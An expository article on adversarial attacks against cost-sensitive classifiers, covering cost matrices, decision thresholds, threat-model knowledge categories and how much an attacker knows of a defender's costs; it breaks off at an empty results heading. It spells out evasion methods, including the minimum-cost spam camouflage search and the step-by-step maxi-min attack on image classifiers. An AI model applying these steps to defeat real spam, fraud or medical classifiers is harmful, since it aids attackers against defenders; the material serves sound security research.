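# What an attacker knows about a classifier's cost matrix: white-box, black-box and partial-knowledge threat models

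## Cost matrices, decision rules and attacks on classifiers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for an email, and malignant or benign for a tumour. A cost-sensitive classifier counts some mistakes as worse than others. For example, missing a malignant tumour is worse than sending a healthy patient for a second test. The defender (the person or organisation that runs the classifier) records how much worse in a table of numbers called the cost matrix. Many classifiers also face an adversary who manipulates the data so that the classifier lets bad items through. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, named spam, intrusion and fraud detection among the fields where this happens. The adversary may know the defender's cost matrix exactly, partly, or not at all.

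The cost matrix moves the decision boundary, the line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. It also measures how much each mistake harms the defender, even when the classifier ignores costs in choosing a label. For example, a missed cancer still seriously harms a hospital whose software always reports the most likely diagnosis.

### The cost matrix and minimum-cost prediction

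The entry C(A,B) of the matrix is the defender's cost of predicting class A when the true class is B. Correct predictions usually have zero cost, so C(A,A) = 0, and all errors have a positive cost. With K classes, the defender then has K(K − 1) costs to choose, which is two for two classes, six for three and 999,000 for a thousand. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money.

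For an input x, the model supplies a probability p(B|x) for each class B. The expected cost of predicting A is the average of the entries in A's row, weighted by those probabilities:

expected cost of A = Σ_B C(A,B) · p(B|x)

Minimum-cost prediction chooses the class for which this sum is smallest. Maximum-probability prediction, the ordinary rule, chooses the most likely class and ignores costs. The two rules often choose different classes. As Elkan noted, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

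The cost-sensitive rule reduces average cost but makes more mistakes. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, compared the two rules on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image collection with a thousand classes, using a matrix in which errors cost from 1 to 200. With no attacker, switching from maximum-probability to minimum-cost prediction cut the average cost per image from 6.47 to 2.38 and lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 61.2%.

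### The threshold in the two-class case

With two classes the whole matrix boils down to a single number. Let p be the probability that the input is positive. A false positive (predicting positive when the truth is negative) costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct answers cost nothing. A positive prediction is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. A negative prediction is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p · C_FN. Predicting positive is cheaper when (1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, which is to say when p is above the cost threshold

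c = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9. The threshold is then c = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. An input with probability p = 0.2 of being positive gets the positive label, although it is four times as likely to be negative, because predicting positive has an expected cost of 0.8 and predicting negative has an expected cost of 1.8. If both errors cost the same, c is 0.5.

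Correct answers sometimes carry a cost or a benefit too. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the formula for that case, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative:

c = (C(1,0) − C(0,0)) / (C(1,0) + C(0,1) − C(0,0) − C(1,1))

In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With benefits counted as negative costs, the formula gives a refusal threshold at a fraud probability of about 0.15 for a $100 payment and about 0.04 for a $1,000 payment. The decision boundary changes with the input because the matrix entries for approval depend on the payment amount.

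The simpler formula depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so c determines the decision boundary but not the size of the losses. For example, a matrix with error costs of 1 and 9 leads to the same prediction on every input as one with error costs of 1,000 and 9,000, but the second defender loses a thousand times as much from each mistake.

Papers differ in how they lay out the cost matrix. Elkan puts predictions in the rows and true classes in the columns, as do Hartnett and colleagues. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (2026) and *Inference Offloading for Cost-Sensitive Binary Classification at the Edge* (2025) do the reverse. The two layouts are easy to confuse, which can lead to the wrong decision threshold. In a heart diagnosis example from *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design*, a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 2, so the threshold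 is 1/3. A reader who swaps the rows and columns would get 2/3.

### Three classes and the probability triangle

A classifier's probabilities for three classes add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each class. Predicting the most probable class divides the triangle into three equal regions that meet at the centre. Costs move the borders between these regions.

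Hartnett and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix in which class 3 is the dangerous one to miss:

| Prediction | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Class 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Writing p1, p2 and p3 for the three probabilities, the expected costs are:

- class 1: p2 + 10·p3
- class 2: p1 + 10·p3
- class 3: 3·p1 + 3·p2

The border between two classes lies where two of these expected costs are equal. Classes 1 and 2 are still divided by p1 = p2, as they would be without costs. The border between classes 1 and 3 is 10·p3 = 3·p1 + 2·p2, and the border between classes 2 and 3 is 10·p3 = 2·p1 + 3·p2. All three cells meet where all three costs are equal. Setting p1 = p2 gives 10·p3 = 5·p1, so p3 is half of p1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The expected cost there is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 for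 predicting class 1 or class 2, and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for predicting class 3.

The cell of class 3 has grown from a third of the triangle to 8/13 of it, about 62%. On the side of the triangle where class 2 has probability zero, the border lies at p3 = 3/13, about 0.23, which matches the two-class formula for error costs of 3 and 10. For an input with probabilities (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), class 1 is by far the most likely, but the minimum-cost prediction is class 3, with an expected cost of 2.25 against 2.55 for class 1.

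Every expected cost is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the borders are straight in this triangle and flat in its higher-dimensional versions. Changing one entry in the cost matrix shifts only the borders that depend on it. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) works this out for a robot that must execute, question or refuse an instruction that may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20 and questioning it costs 2, and the robot executes only when the probability of "clear" exceeds 5 times that of "ambiguous" plus 2 times that of "infeasible" plus 18 times that of "unsafe". Raising the 20 to a larger number u changes the 18 to u − 2 but leaves the region in which the robot refuses unchanged.

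### Evasion attacks, bounded perturbations and calibration

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the label the attacker wants, without altering the training data or the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the altered inputs adversarial examples, which resemble the original by some measure of distance but change the prediction to the attacker's choice. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, distinguishes error-specific attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, from error-generic attacks, for which any wrong class will do. This difference matters to the defender when errors have unequal costs. Under the matrix above, misclassifying a class 1 input costs 1 if it is labelled class 2 and 3 if it is labelled class 3. Some attackers care less about the label than about the defender's losses, and a cost-maximising attack changes inputs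 so that the mistakes cost the defender as much as possible. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) points out that a small adjustment of the threshold undoes an attack that has only just crossed the boundary, so an attacker does better to keep changing the input until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence.

Without some limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a tumour with a picture of a cat, so researchers study bounded perturbations. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change. Hartnett and colleagues set ε to 16, and acknowledged that they used this kind of bound for mathematical convenience and that others had criticised it for safety-critical work. Biggio and colleagues use a more general limit, a maximum distance d_max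 from the original, with the distance chosen to suit the application, such as a number of words for spam. A permitted change to the input moves the point in the triangle by an amount that depends on the model. Suppose an input of true class 3 has probabilities (0.60, 0.10, 0.30). Minimum-cost prediction classifies it correctly, since class 3 has the lowest expected cost, 2.1. If a perturbation shifts the probabilities to (0.75, 0.10, 0.15), class 1 has the lowest expected cost, 1.6, but predicting it costs the defender 10 because the true class is still 3.

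A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, show why a cost threshold depends on calibration. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and getting caught without one costs 0.9, the same 1-to-9 ratio as before, so the threshold is 0.1. If the forecast is calibrated, taking the umbrella whenever the stated chance of rain is at least 10% is the best policy for someone who has only that forecast, even if a better one exists. But if rain falls on 15% of the days with a stated chance of 5%, the policy wrongly leaves the umbrella at home on all of those days. A forecast of 60% that should have been 90% doesn't change the decision, because both are above the threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) makes the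 more general point that calibration matters where the costs of two actions cross. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful model, since, as Gopalan and Hu note, a forecaster who states the average frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. It is also an average over ordinary inputs, so good calibration on ordinary data is no evidence of good calibration on inputs that an attacker has altered.

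### The defender's costs and the attacker's costs

Papers on attacks use the word "cost" for two quantities. Misclassification costs are borne by the defender and make up the entries of the cost matrix. Manipulation cost is the attacker's cost of changing an input, and it is not part of the matrix.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek define manipulation cost in its simplest form, as a cost per unit of change for each input feature, summed over all features. Real costs are less regular. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) observe that buying new domain names is cheaper for a spammer than renting new servers, and that removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft. The cost of a change can therefore depend on both the feature and the direction of the change. A limit such as d_max caps the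 total cost of an attacker's changes.

The terms "cost-aware" and "cost-sensitive" are easy to confuse. The first, in the title by Chen and colleagues, refers to the attacker's outlay, and the second, in the title by Hartnett and colleagues, refers to the defender's losses. Chen and colleagues report that their best detector of spam links on Twitter raised the cost of evasion 10.6 times over ordinary training. That helps the defender, but the figure measures what the spammer spends. In the two-class example above, a missed positive costs the defender 9 however much the attacker spent to get it through.

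A fixed budget limits which changes an attacker can make, and therefore which mistakes the attacker can cause. The cost matrix determines how much each of those mistakes hurts the defender. A mistake that is easy to cause may do little harm, or it may have the highest cost in the matrix.

### Where the matrix sits in a system

In the simplest arrangement, the model computes its probabilities without regard to costs, and a final step multiplies them by the matrix and picks the class with the lowest expected cost. Hartnett and colleagues built their classifiers this way, on top of neural networks that other researchers had already trained. Derner's robot works the same way, so its operator can put in a new matrix without refitting anything. Elkan recommended this arrangement for the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, with the model trained on the data as given.

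A two-class system can also keep the threshold and discard the matrix. scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, includes a tool that tunes the threshold to given gains and costs. The threshold that works best in practice may differ from the theoretical c. For naive Bayes, a simple method that usually ranks inputs correctly but whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, Elkan advises finding the threshold by experiment. With more than two classes, a single threshold is not enough. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (2025) replaces the rule "take the largest probability" with a set of thresholds, one for each class, that divides the triangle into regions. The user can choose these thresholds after training.

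The third place is the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises. *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class* (2016) builds the cost matrix into this objective. The costs then shape the model's parameters, and the running system need not contain a separate cost table. If the costs are instead applied from a separate table in a final step, someone who copies the network's parameters but not that step learns nothing about the costs.

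## Threat models and the place of the cost matrix in them

A threat model describes the attacker that a defender prepares for. It usually covers the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change the data. *Wild Patterns* uses these three categories, and NIST adds the stage of learning at which the attack takes place. A cost matrix would fit under the attacker's knowledge, but the standard lists do not mention one.

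### The standard knowledge categories

*Wild Patterns* lists four things that an attacker may know:

- the training data
- the features, which are the properties of an input that the classifier measures
- the learning algorithm, along with the objective function that it minimises during training
- the trained parameters and the hyperparameters (settings that the designer chooses)

An attacker who knows all four has perfect knowledge, and the attack is white-box. In a limited-knowledge or grey-box attack, the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the training data or the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, label it with the classifier's outputs, and train a surrogate model on which to prepare the attack. A black-box attacker starts with no substantial knowledge of any of the four and learns by sending queries. *Wild Patterns* cautions that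 even a "zero knowledge" attacker knows something. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it looks for malware, and also needs some idea of which features it uses, because changing anything else has no effect.

NIST defines the same terms more loosely. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

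For attackers with partial knowledge, NIST points to the FAIL framework, which Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, proposed because they found the usual labels too rigid. A commercial malware detector, for example, can combine a publicly known architecture with private data and a mixture of known and secret features. They also noticed that researchers used "black-box" inconsistently, both for an attacker who knew all the features and for one who saw only the raw data. FAIL describes an attacker by four things: features, algorithms, instances (the training examples) and leverage (the set of features the attacker can modify). Leverage is related to manipulation cost, but not to the defender's losses.

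### Where the matrix would fit

None of these schemes has an entry for the cost matrix. Where it would fit depends on where the defender keeps the costs.

If the system applies a table of costs to the model's output, that table is part of the decision function, the whole procedure that turns an input into a label. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) lists the decision function and its parameters as a separate item of attacker knowledge. An attacker with full access to the decision function can read the table but can't be sure of the units, because multiplying all the costs by the same positive number changes no prediction.

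If the system keeps only a threshold, that threshold is a hyperparameter, and both *Wild Patterns* and NIST include hyperparameters in what a white-box attacker knows. In the two-class case, an attacker can infer from a threshold of 0.1 that the error costs have a 1-to-9 ratio, but only if the defender calculated the threshold from the costs instead of tuning it by experiment.

If the costs were used in training, the matrix is part of the objective function, which *Wild Patterns* groups with the learning algorithm. An attacker who knows the objective function therefore knows the matrix, but one who has stolen only the trained parameters does not.

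A defender who predicts the most probable class may have no cost matrix anywhere in the system. The costs still exist, but only in the defender's accounts or judgement. An attacker can then know all four items on the *Wild Patterns* list, and have what NIST calls full knowledge of the system, without knowing any of the costs.

NIST's definition of white-box attacks also covers adaptive attacks, where the evaluator records which protections the attacker knows about. Minimum-cost prediction could count as one of these protections. The record would then show whether the attacker knows that the defender uses costs, but not whether the attacker knows their values.

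The usual lists of goals have the same gap. *Wild Patterns* has error-specific and error-generic attacks, but no category for attackers who want the most expensive mistake. Its general formula does leave room for them. It describes the best attack as the permitted change that maximises

𝒜(D′, θ)

where D′ is the set of altered inputs and θ is what the attacker knows. The function 𝒜 could be the defender's total loss. But the attacker would need the cost matrix to calculate it, and *Wild Patterns* defines θ as the training data, features, algorithm and parameters only.

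### Separating the model from the matrix

In 2019, Hartnett and colleagues pointed out that an attacker may not know the defender's cost matrix, or may know only part of it, so the matrix "becomes part of the white-box/black-box characterization". They then assumed that the attacker knew the matrix, and left imperfect knowledge to future work.

Simply adding the cost matrix to the list of things a white-box attacker knows would create a new confusion. The label "grey-box" would then cover both an attacker who has the network but not the costs and one who has the costs but not the network, although the two face quite different difficulties. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its predictions, identifies a similar problem in its own field, where the usual labels merge what the attacker knows about the inside of the model with what the running system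 returns to its users. The survey describes these separately, and the same approach works for the model and the matrix.

In the grid below, "the model" means the part of the system that computes the probabilities.

| | Attacker knows the matrix | Attacker knows part of the matrix | Attacker does not know the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker knows the model** | Can calculate the expected cost of every prediction for any input | Can calculate the probabilities, but only some of the costs | Can calculate the probabilities, but can't tell which mistakes hurt most |
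| **Attacker does not know the model** | Can tell which mistakes hurt most, but needs queries or a surrogate to find out how to cause them | Can make a partial ranking of the mistakes, and needs queries or a surrogate to cause them | Needs queries or a surrogate to cause mistakes, and can't tell which hurt most |

The case in the top right cell arises easily in practice. If a company adds its own private costs to a publicly released network, an attacker can download the network but not the matrix. The bottom left cell would apply to a public agency that has to publish how it weighs errors but keeps its model secret.

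All of the experiments by Hartnett and colleagues belong in the left column. They prepared attacks on one network, then used them against that same network in the white-box tests and against two other networks in the "black-box" tests. The black-box attacks were only slightly less effective, which is evidence that hiding the network gives little protection. The attacks that relied on costs always used the defender's actual matrix, so the experiments don't show whether hiding the matrix would help.

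The spam game of Dalvi and colleagues belongs in the top left cell because it assumes complete information, although they considered this unlikely in practice and thought a rough guess more plausible. There is a case for testing the left column first, since *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* advises designers to assume they can keep very little secret, which is close to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography. But a test in the left column measures the harm a fully informed attacker can do, and one who has to guess the costs may do much less.

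### Degrees of partial knowledge

The middle column covers a wide range of attackers. The table below lists how much an attacker might know about the matrix, from its exact values to nothing. It uses the earlier three-class matrix, in which missing class 3 costs 10, a false alarm for class 3 costs 3, and confusing classes 1 and 2 costs 1.

| Grade | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
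| Exact values | Every cost, in the defender's own units | The costs are $10,000, $3,000 and $1,000 |
| Values up to scale | The ratios between the costs | The costs are in the ratio 10 : 3 : 1 |
| Sensitive classes | Which classes are expensive to get wrong | Class 3 is the one that the defender must not miss |
| A range | A set of matrices that includes the right one | Missing class 3 costs between 5 and 20 times as much as confusing classes 1 and 2 |
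| A prior | A probability for each possible matrix | That figure is 5 or 20, with equal probability |
| Nothing | Only that mistakes have some cost | Any positive numbers are possible |

These grades of knowledge don't have a strict order, because a narrow range of possible costs can be more useful to an attacker than a list of sensitive classes. An attacker can also have different grades of knowledge about different entries. For example, they might know the price of a second scan to the dollar but have only a rough idea of what a missed tumour costs a hospital.

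An attacker who knows the costs only up to scale can still find the most harmful mistake, because scaling preserves their order and ratios. The attacker needs exact values to compare the harm with the money spent on the attack. Suppose an attacker has to spend $500 to cause one mistake and wants to cause at least that much damage. If the attacker knows only that the costs of two mistakes are in a ratio of 1 to 9, they can't tell whether the attack is worthwhile, because the more expensive mistake could cost the defender $9 or $9,000.

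Attackers are rarely completely ignorant of the costs, for the same reason that *Wild Patterns* gives for doubting zero knowledge of a model. Anyone can work out that missing a malignant tumour is worse than a false alarm, but how much worse is much harder to guess. Hartnett and colleagues ask whether it is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse, and consider this hard to answer even for the defender. An outsider's general knowledge therefore tends to give the order of the costs but not their ratios.

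How much the attacker has to find out depends on the structure of the matrix. Only the ratios between the K(K − 1) error costs affect the predictions, which leaves K(K − 1) − 1 free ratios: 1 for two classes, 5 for three and 998,999 for a thousand. But a defender is unlikely to choose 999,000 numbers one at a time. Hartnett and colleagues split their thousand classes into 900 insensitive and 100 sensitive ones, and used only four distinct costs:

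| Mistake | Cost | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two insensitive classes | 1 | 809,100 |
| Confusing two sensitive classes | 2 | 9,900 |
| Labelling an insensitive class as sensitive | 5 | 90,000 |
| Labelling a sensitive class as insensitive | 200 | 90,000 |

An attacker who knows how the classes are grouped has to learn only 3 ratios instead of 998,999. The grouping is one yes-or-no fact for each class, and in a medical system much of it would be common knowledge.

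Knowing the grouping helps an attacker even without the ratios. An attacker who picked one of the 999,000 possible mistakes at random would cause the defender an average cost of about 19.3. One who knows only that labelling a sensitive class as insensitive is the worst kind of mistake would cause a cost of 200 every time, about ten times as much. This comparison assumes that the attacker can cause any mistake at will, which a limit on perturbations usually prevents. When the worst mistake is impossible or takes much more effort than the others, the attacker needs the ratios to choose between the remaining options.

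*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines a true class as sensitive if at least one way of misclassifying it has a cost above zero. The wrong labels with a cost above zero are that class's cost-sensitive targets. (The paper writes the true class first, the reverse of the order used here.) The paper assumes that an attacker has no significant incentive to cause a mistake with a cost of zero. This is reasonable if the attacker wants to hurt the defender. But a fraudster wants whichever mistake makes money, and the defender's costs don't determine which mistake that is.

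### What evaders and cost-maximisers need to know

How much the cost matrix matters to an attacker depends on the attacker's goal, because its two roles serve different goals. An attacker trying to evade the classifier needs to know where the decision boundary is, while one trying to maximise the defender's costs needs to know the cost of each mistake.

Suppose a bank blocks a payment when the probability of fraud is above 0.1, because missing a fraud costs it nine times as much as blocking a legitimate payment. A fraudster has a copy of the bank's model, which gives their payment a probability of 0.6. If the fraudster wrongly assumes that the threshold is 0.5 and changes the payment until the probability is 0.4, the bank still blocks it. The attack fails because the fraudster knows the model but not the threshold that the bank applies to its output.

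A fraudster with the full deployed decision rule would not make this error, because they could run the rule on altered payments and see exactly when the bank stops blocking them. They don't need to know the bank's actual losses or that a 1-to-9 cost ratio determined the boundary. Likewise, in the formulas of Dalvi and colleagues, the defender's payoffs affect the spammer's choice of changes only through the filter's threshold.

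Many evaders can work from hard-label queries, without a copy of the rule. In such a query, the attacker submits an input and sees only the predicted class. NIST calls attacks that rely on these queries decision-based and describes one, the Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the decision boundary. According to NIST, recent black-box methods can often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. If the defender uses minimum-cost prediction, the labels already reflect the costs, so the attacker finds the shifted boundary without knowing why it shifted. Separate knowledge of the matrix helps mainly when the attacker has the model but can neither see nor query the final decision step.

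A cost-maximising attacker has to compare mistakes. Suppose that, with the same effort, an attacker can either make a hospital miss one case of class 3 or cause four false alarms by getting class 1 scans labelled as class 3. Under the three-class matrix, the missed case costs 10 and the four false alarms cost 4 × 3 = 12, so the false alarms do more damage. If missing a case of class 3 cost 20, the missed case would do more damage. An attacker who knew only that class 3 was the sensitive class would probably choose the missed case in both situations, and would be wrong in the first.

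Whether the attacker can learn the cost of missing class 3 from the system depends on the hospital's prediction rule. Suppose the hospital predicts the class with the lowest expected cost, and a scan has class probabilities (0.8, 0, 0.2). Predicting class 3 has an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If missing class 3 costs 10, predicting class 1 has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the hospital predicts class 1. If missing class 3 costs 20, predicting class 1 has an expected cost of 4, so the hospital predicts class 3. An attacker who knows the probabilities and the other costs can therefore use this one scan to tell which of the two cost matrices the hospital uses.

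With maximum-probability prediction, the hospital predicts class 1 in both cases, because class 1 is the most likely. The rule does not use the costs, so two hospitals with the same network and very different losses would give identical answers to every query. If the costs did not influence training either, even a complete copy of the system would not show the attacker which hospital would lose more from a missed case.

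## Attacks by an adversary who knows the matrix

Two studies show what an attacker who knows both the model and the cost matrix can do. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues calculated the lowest-cost way for a spammer to get past a filter. In 2019, Hartnett and colleagues attacked image classifiers to maximize the cost of the defender's mistakes. The spam filter was a standard type at the time, and the image networks date from around 2018, so the figures below are historical.

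### How costs set the spam filter's threshold

Dalvi and colleagues describe the defender's stakes as utilities, which are costs with the sign reversed. In their experiments, the filter gained 1 for every correct label and lost 1 for every spam message it let through. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate email, depending on the version of the experiment. They made this penalty large because an extra spam message is a small nuisance, while a lost email can be a disaster.

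The filter used naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale to the log odds of the email x:

LO(x) = ln( P(+|x) / P(−|x) )

Here + stands for spam and − for legitimate email. Words that are common in spam raise the log odds, and words that are common in legitimate email lower them. If U(A,B) is the filter's utility for predicting A when the truth is B, the filter should block the email when

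P(+|x) / P(−|x) > (U(−,−) − U(+,−)) / (U(+,+) − U(−,+))

The numerator of the fraction on the right is what the filter loses by blocking a legitimate email instead of delivering it, and the denominator is what it gains by blocking a spam message instead of delivering it. The natural logarithm of the fraction is the log threshold, LT.

| Penalty for blocking a legitimate email | Fraction | Log threshold | Equivalent cost threshold c |
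|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11/2 = 5.5 | 1.70 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 101/2 = 50.5 | 3.92 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1,001/2 = 500.5 | 6.22 | 0.998 |

The difference between the log odds and the log threshold is the gap:

gap(x) = LO(x) − LT

The filter blocks an email if its gap is positive. The size of the gap is the amount of evidence the spammer has to cancel out.

### The search for the cheapest disguise

Each change the spammer can make to an email has a manipulation cost and lowers the log odds by a certain amount. The best attack is the minimum-cost set of changes that lowers the log odds by at least gap(x). Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage. The spammer uses it only if its cost is less than the gain from getting the message through, and otherwise sends the email unchanged.

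A higher penalty for blocking legitimate email raises the filter's threshold, so the spammer has to change less. Suppose a spam email has log odds of 5, and the spammer can add three harmless words that lower the log odds by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 1.70, so the spammer must lower the log odds by 3.30 and needs all three words. With a penalty of 100, the spammer must lower them by only 1.08, and the first word is enough. With a penalty of 1,000, the log odds are already below the threshold, and the filter delivers the email unchanged.

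A spammer who is unsure of the log threshold may add too few words or pay for more than necessary.

If every word costs the same, the spammer can add the most effective words first. If costs differ, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Dalvi and colleagues therefore rounded the log odds to whole steps and solved the problem one feature at a time. To close a gap of w steps using the first i features, their algorithm tries every possible change to feature i. For each change, it adds the cost of that change to the lowest cost of closing the rest of the gap with the first i − 1 features, then keeps the lowest total. This took less than 5 milliseconds per email when all changes cost the same, and about 500 milliseconds when the cost of a word depended on its length.

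Researchers still use this kind of calculation. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) gives the exact minimum manipulation cost of evading several phishing detectors. More accurate detectors did not have a higher median evasion cost as long as low-cost changes remained available. Doubling the cost of these changes doubled the median from 2 to 4 but did not change which three features were edited most often.

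### Missed spam before and after the attack

Dalvi and colleagues tested their attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They split the collection into ten parts and tested each part with a filter trained on the other nine. The spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through, and could disguise messages in one of three ways:

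- adding words at a cost of 1 each, so that up to 20 words were worth adding
- adding words at a cost of 0.1 per character, which allowed about 200 characters
- replacing words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each

An adversary-aware version of the filter then responds to the attack. It is given the spammer's gains and costs, so it can repeat the spammer's calculation. For each incoming email, it works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into exactly that email, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It also assumes that a spammer would never send a message undisguised if a low-cost disguise would get it through, so it treats an email that looks like such undisguised spam as probably legitimate.

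The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

| Attack and filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, ordinary filter | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, adversary-aware filter | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added characters, ordinary filter | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added characters, adversary-aware filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
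| Synonyms, ordinary filter | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms, adversary-aware filter | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Without an attack, the filter misses 71 more spam messages under the cost matrix with the highest penalty than under the one with the lowest. Under attack, this difference almost disappears. A budget of 20 words is enough to close the gap for every message, even at the lowest threshold.

The ordinary filter blocked one or two legitimate emails in each case. The adversary-aware filter blocked one in the synonym test with a penalty of 10 and none in the other cases. This difference matters a great deal when the penalty is 1,000. The counts imply an average utility per email of about 0.54 for the ordinary filter before the attack, 0.32 after the spammer adds words, and 0.89 for the adversary-aware filter. The adversary-aware filter does better under attack than the ordinary filter does without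 one because its opponent is completely predictable.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take many turns in the version with added words. With a penalty of 1,000, the sides never settled into a stable state, and the filter's utility alternated between two values. Once spammers used harmless words, those words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them and the words looked harmless again.

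### The assumption of complete information

These results depend on complete information, which Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely in practice. They listed incomplete information among the next steps for research and wrote that the best strategies would have to be robust to imprecise knowledge.

The assumption covers more than the spammer's knowledge of the threshold. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) retraces the game and finds that it relies on the assumption at several steps. The spammer knows everything about the filter, the filter is designed to expect the spammer's best attack, and it has enough information about the spammer to calculate that attack for any email. The adversary-aware filter's low counts depend on the last two conditions.

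Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, call complete information unrealistic in security and replace part of it with probabilities. Their filter has a probability distribution over the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs. It draws many possible spammers from this distribution, calculates the best attack for each, and counts how often each attack is best. The method models the defender's uncertainty about the attacker. It includes the attacker's doubts about the filter only as something for the defender to estimate, so it doesn't measure how much a spammer loses by not knowing the defender's costs.

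The spammer's goal is also narrower than harming the defender. With a penalty of 1,000, blocking one legitimate email leaves the defender 1,001 units worse off than delivering it, while letting through all 481 spam messages leaves the defender 2 × 481 = 962 units worse off than blocking them. A cost-maximising attacker would therefore rather get one legitimate email blocked than get all the spam through. The game rules this out because the spammer can alter only spam and gains nothing when the filter blocks legitimate email.

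### The maxi-min attack

Hartnett and colleagues designed an attack for someone who does want to increase the defender's costs. They call it the maximum minimum expected cost attack, or maxi-min attack, and believed that they were the first to study attacks that directly maximise cost. The attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

min_A Σ_B C(A,B) · p(B|x + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16

In words, the attacker raises the expected cost of the defender's cheapest prediction. Starting from a small random change to the image, the attack repeats these steps:

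1. Run the altered image through the network to get a probability for each class.
2. Use the cost matrix to calculate the expected cost of every possible prediction.
3. Take the lowest of these expected costs.
4. Work out for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase that cost, and change every pixel slightly in that direction.
5. If a pixel is now more than 16 away from its original value, move it back to the limit.

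Without using the true class, the attack pushes the class probabilities for every image towards the point where all predictions have the same expected cost, because the lowest expected cost is highest there. In the earlier three-class example, this point is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with an expected cost of 2.4.

A targeted attack instead picks one wrong class and raises its probability as far as possible. Making the defender predict class 1 when the true class is 3 has a cost of 10. When the true class is 1, the highest-cost mistake is predicting class 3, with a cost of 3. Both costs exceed 2.4, so an attacker who could always reach the target should prefer the targeted attack. Hartnett and colleagues make the same argument but point out that attackers can rarely solve the optimisation problem exactly. A targeted attack that falls short may leave the correct label in place, at zero cost to the defender.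 A maxi-min attack can succeed partially because it only has to make the model less certain in a way that raises the defender's cost.

The same comparison is possible for their ImageNet matrix, which has 900 insensitive and 100 sensitive classes and costs of 1, 2, 5 and 200. Every class has the same number of test images, so one image in ten belongs to a sensitive class. If an attacker could always cause the most expensive mistake, mistakes on sensitive images would cost 200 and mistakes on the others 5, an average of 24.5 per image. A maxi-min attack that reached its goal would give every prediction an expected cost of only about 4.9, with a combined probability of about 2% for the sensitive classes.

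### Results on ImageNet

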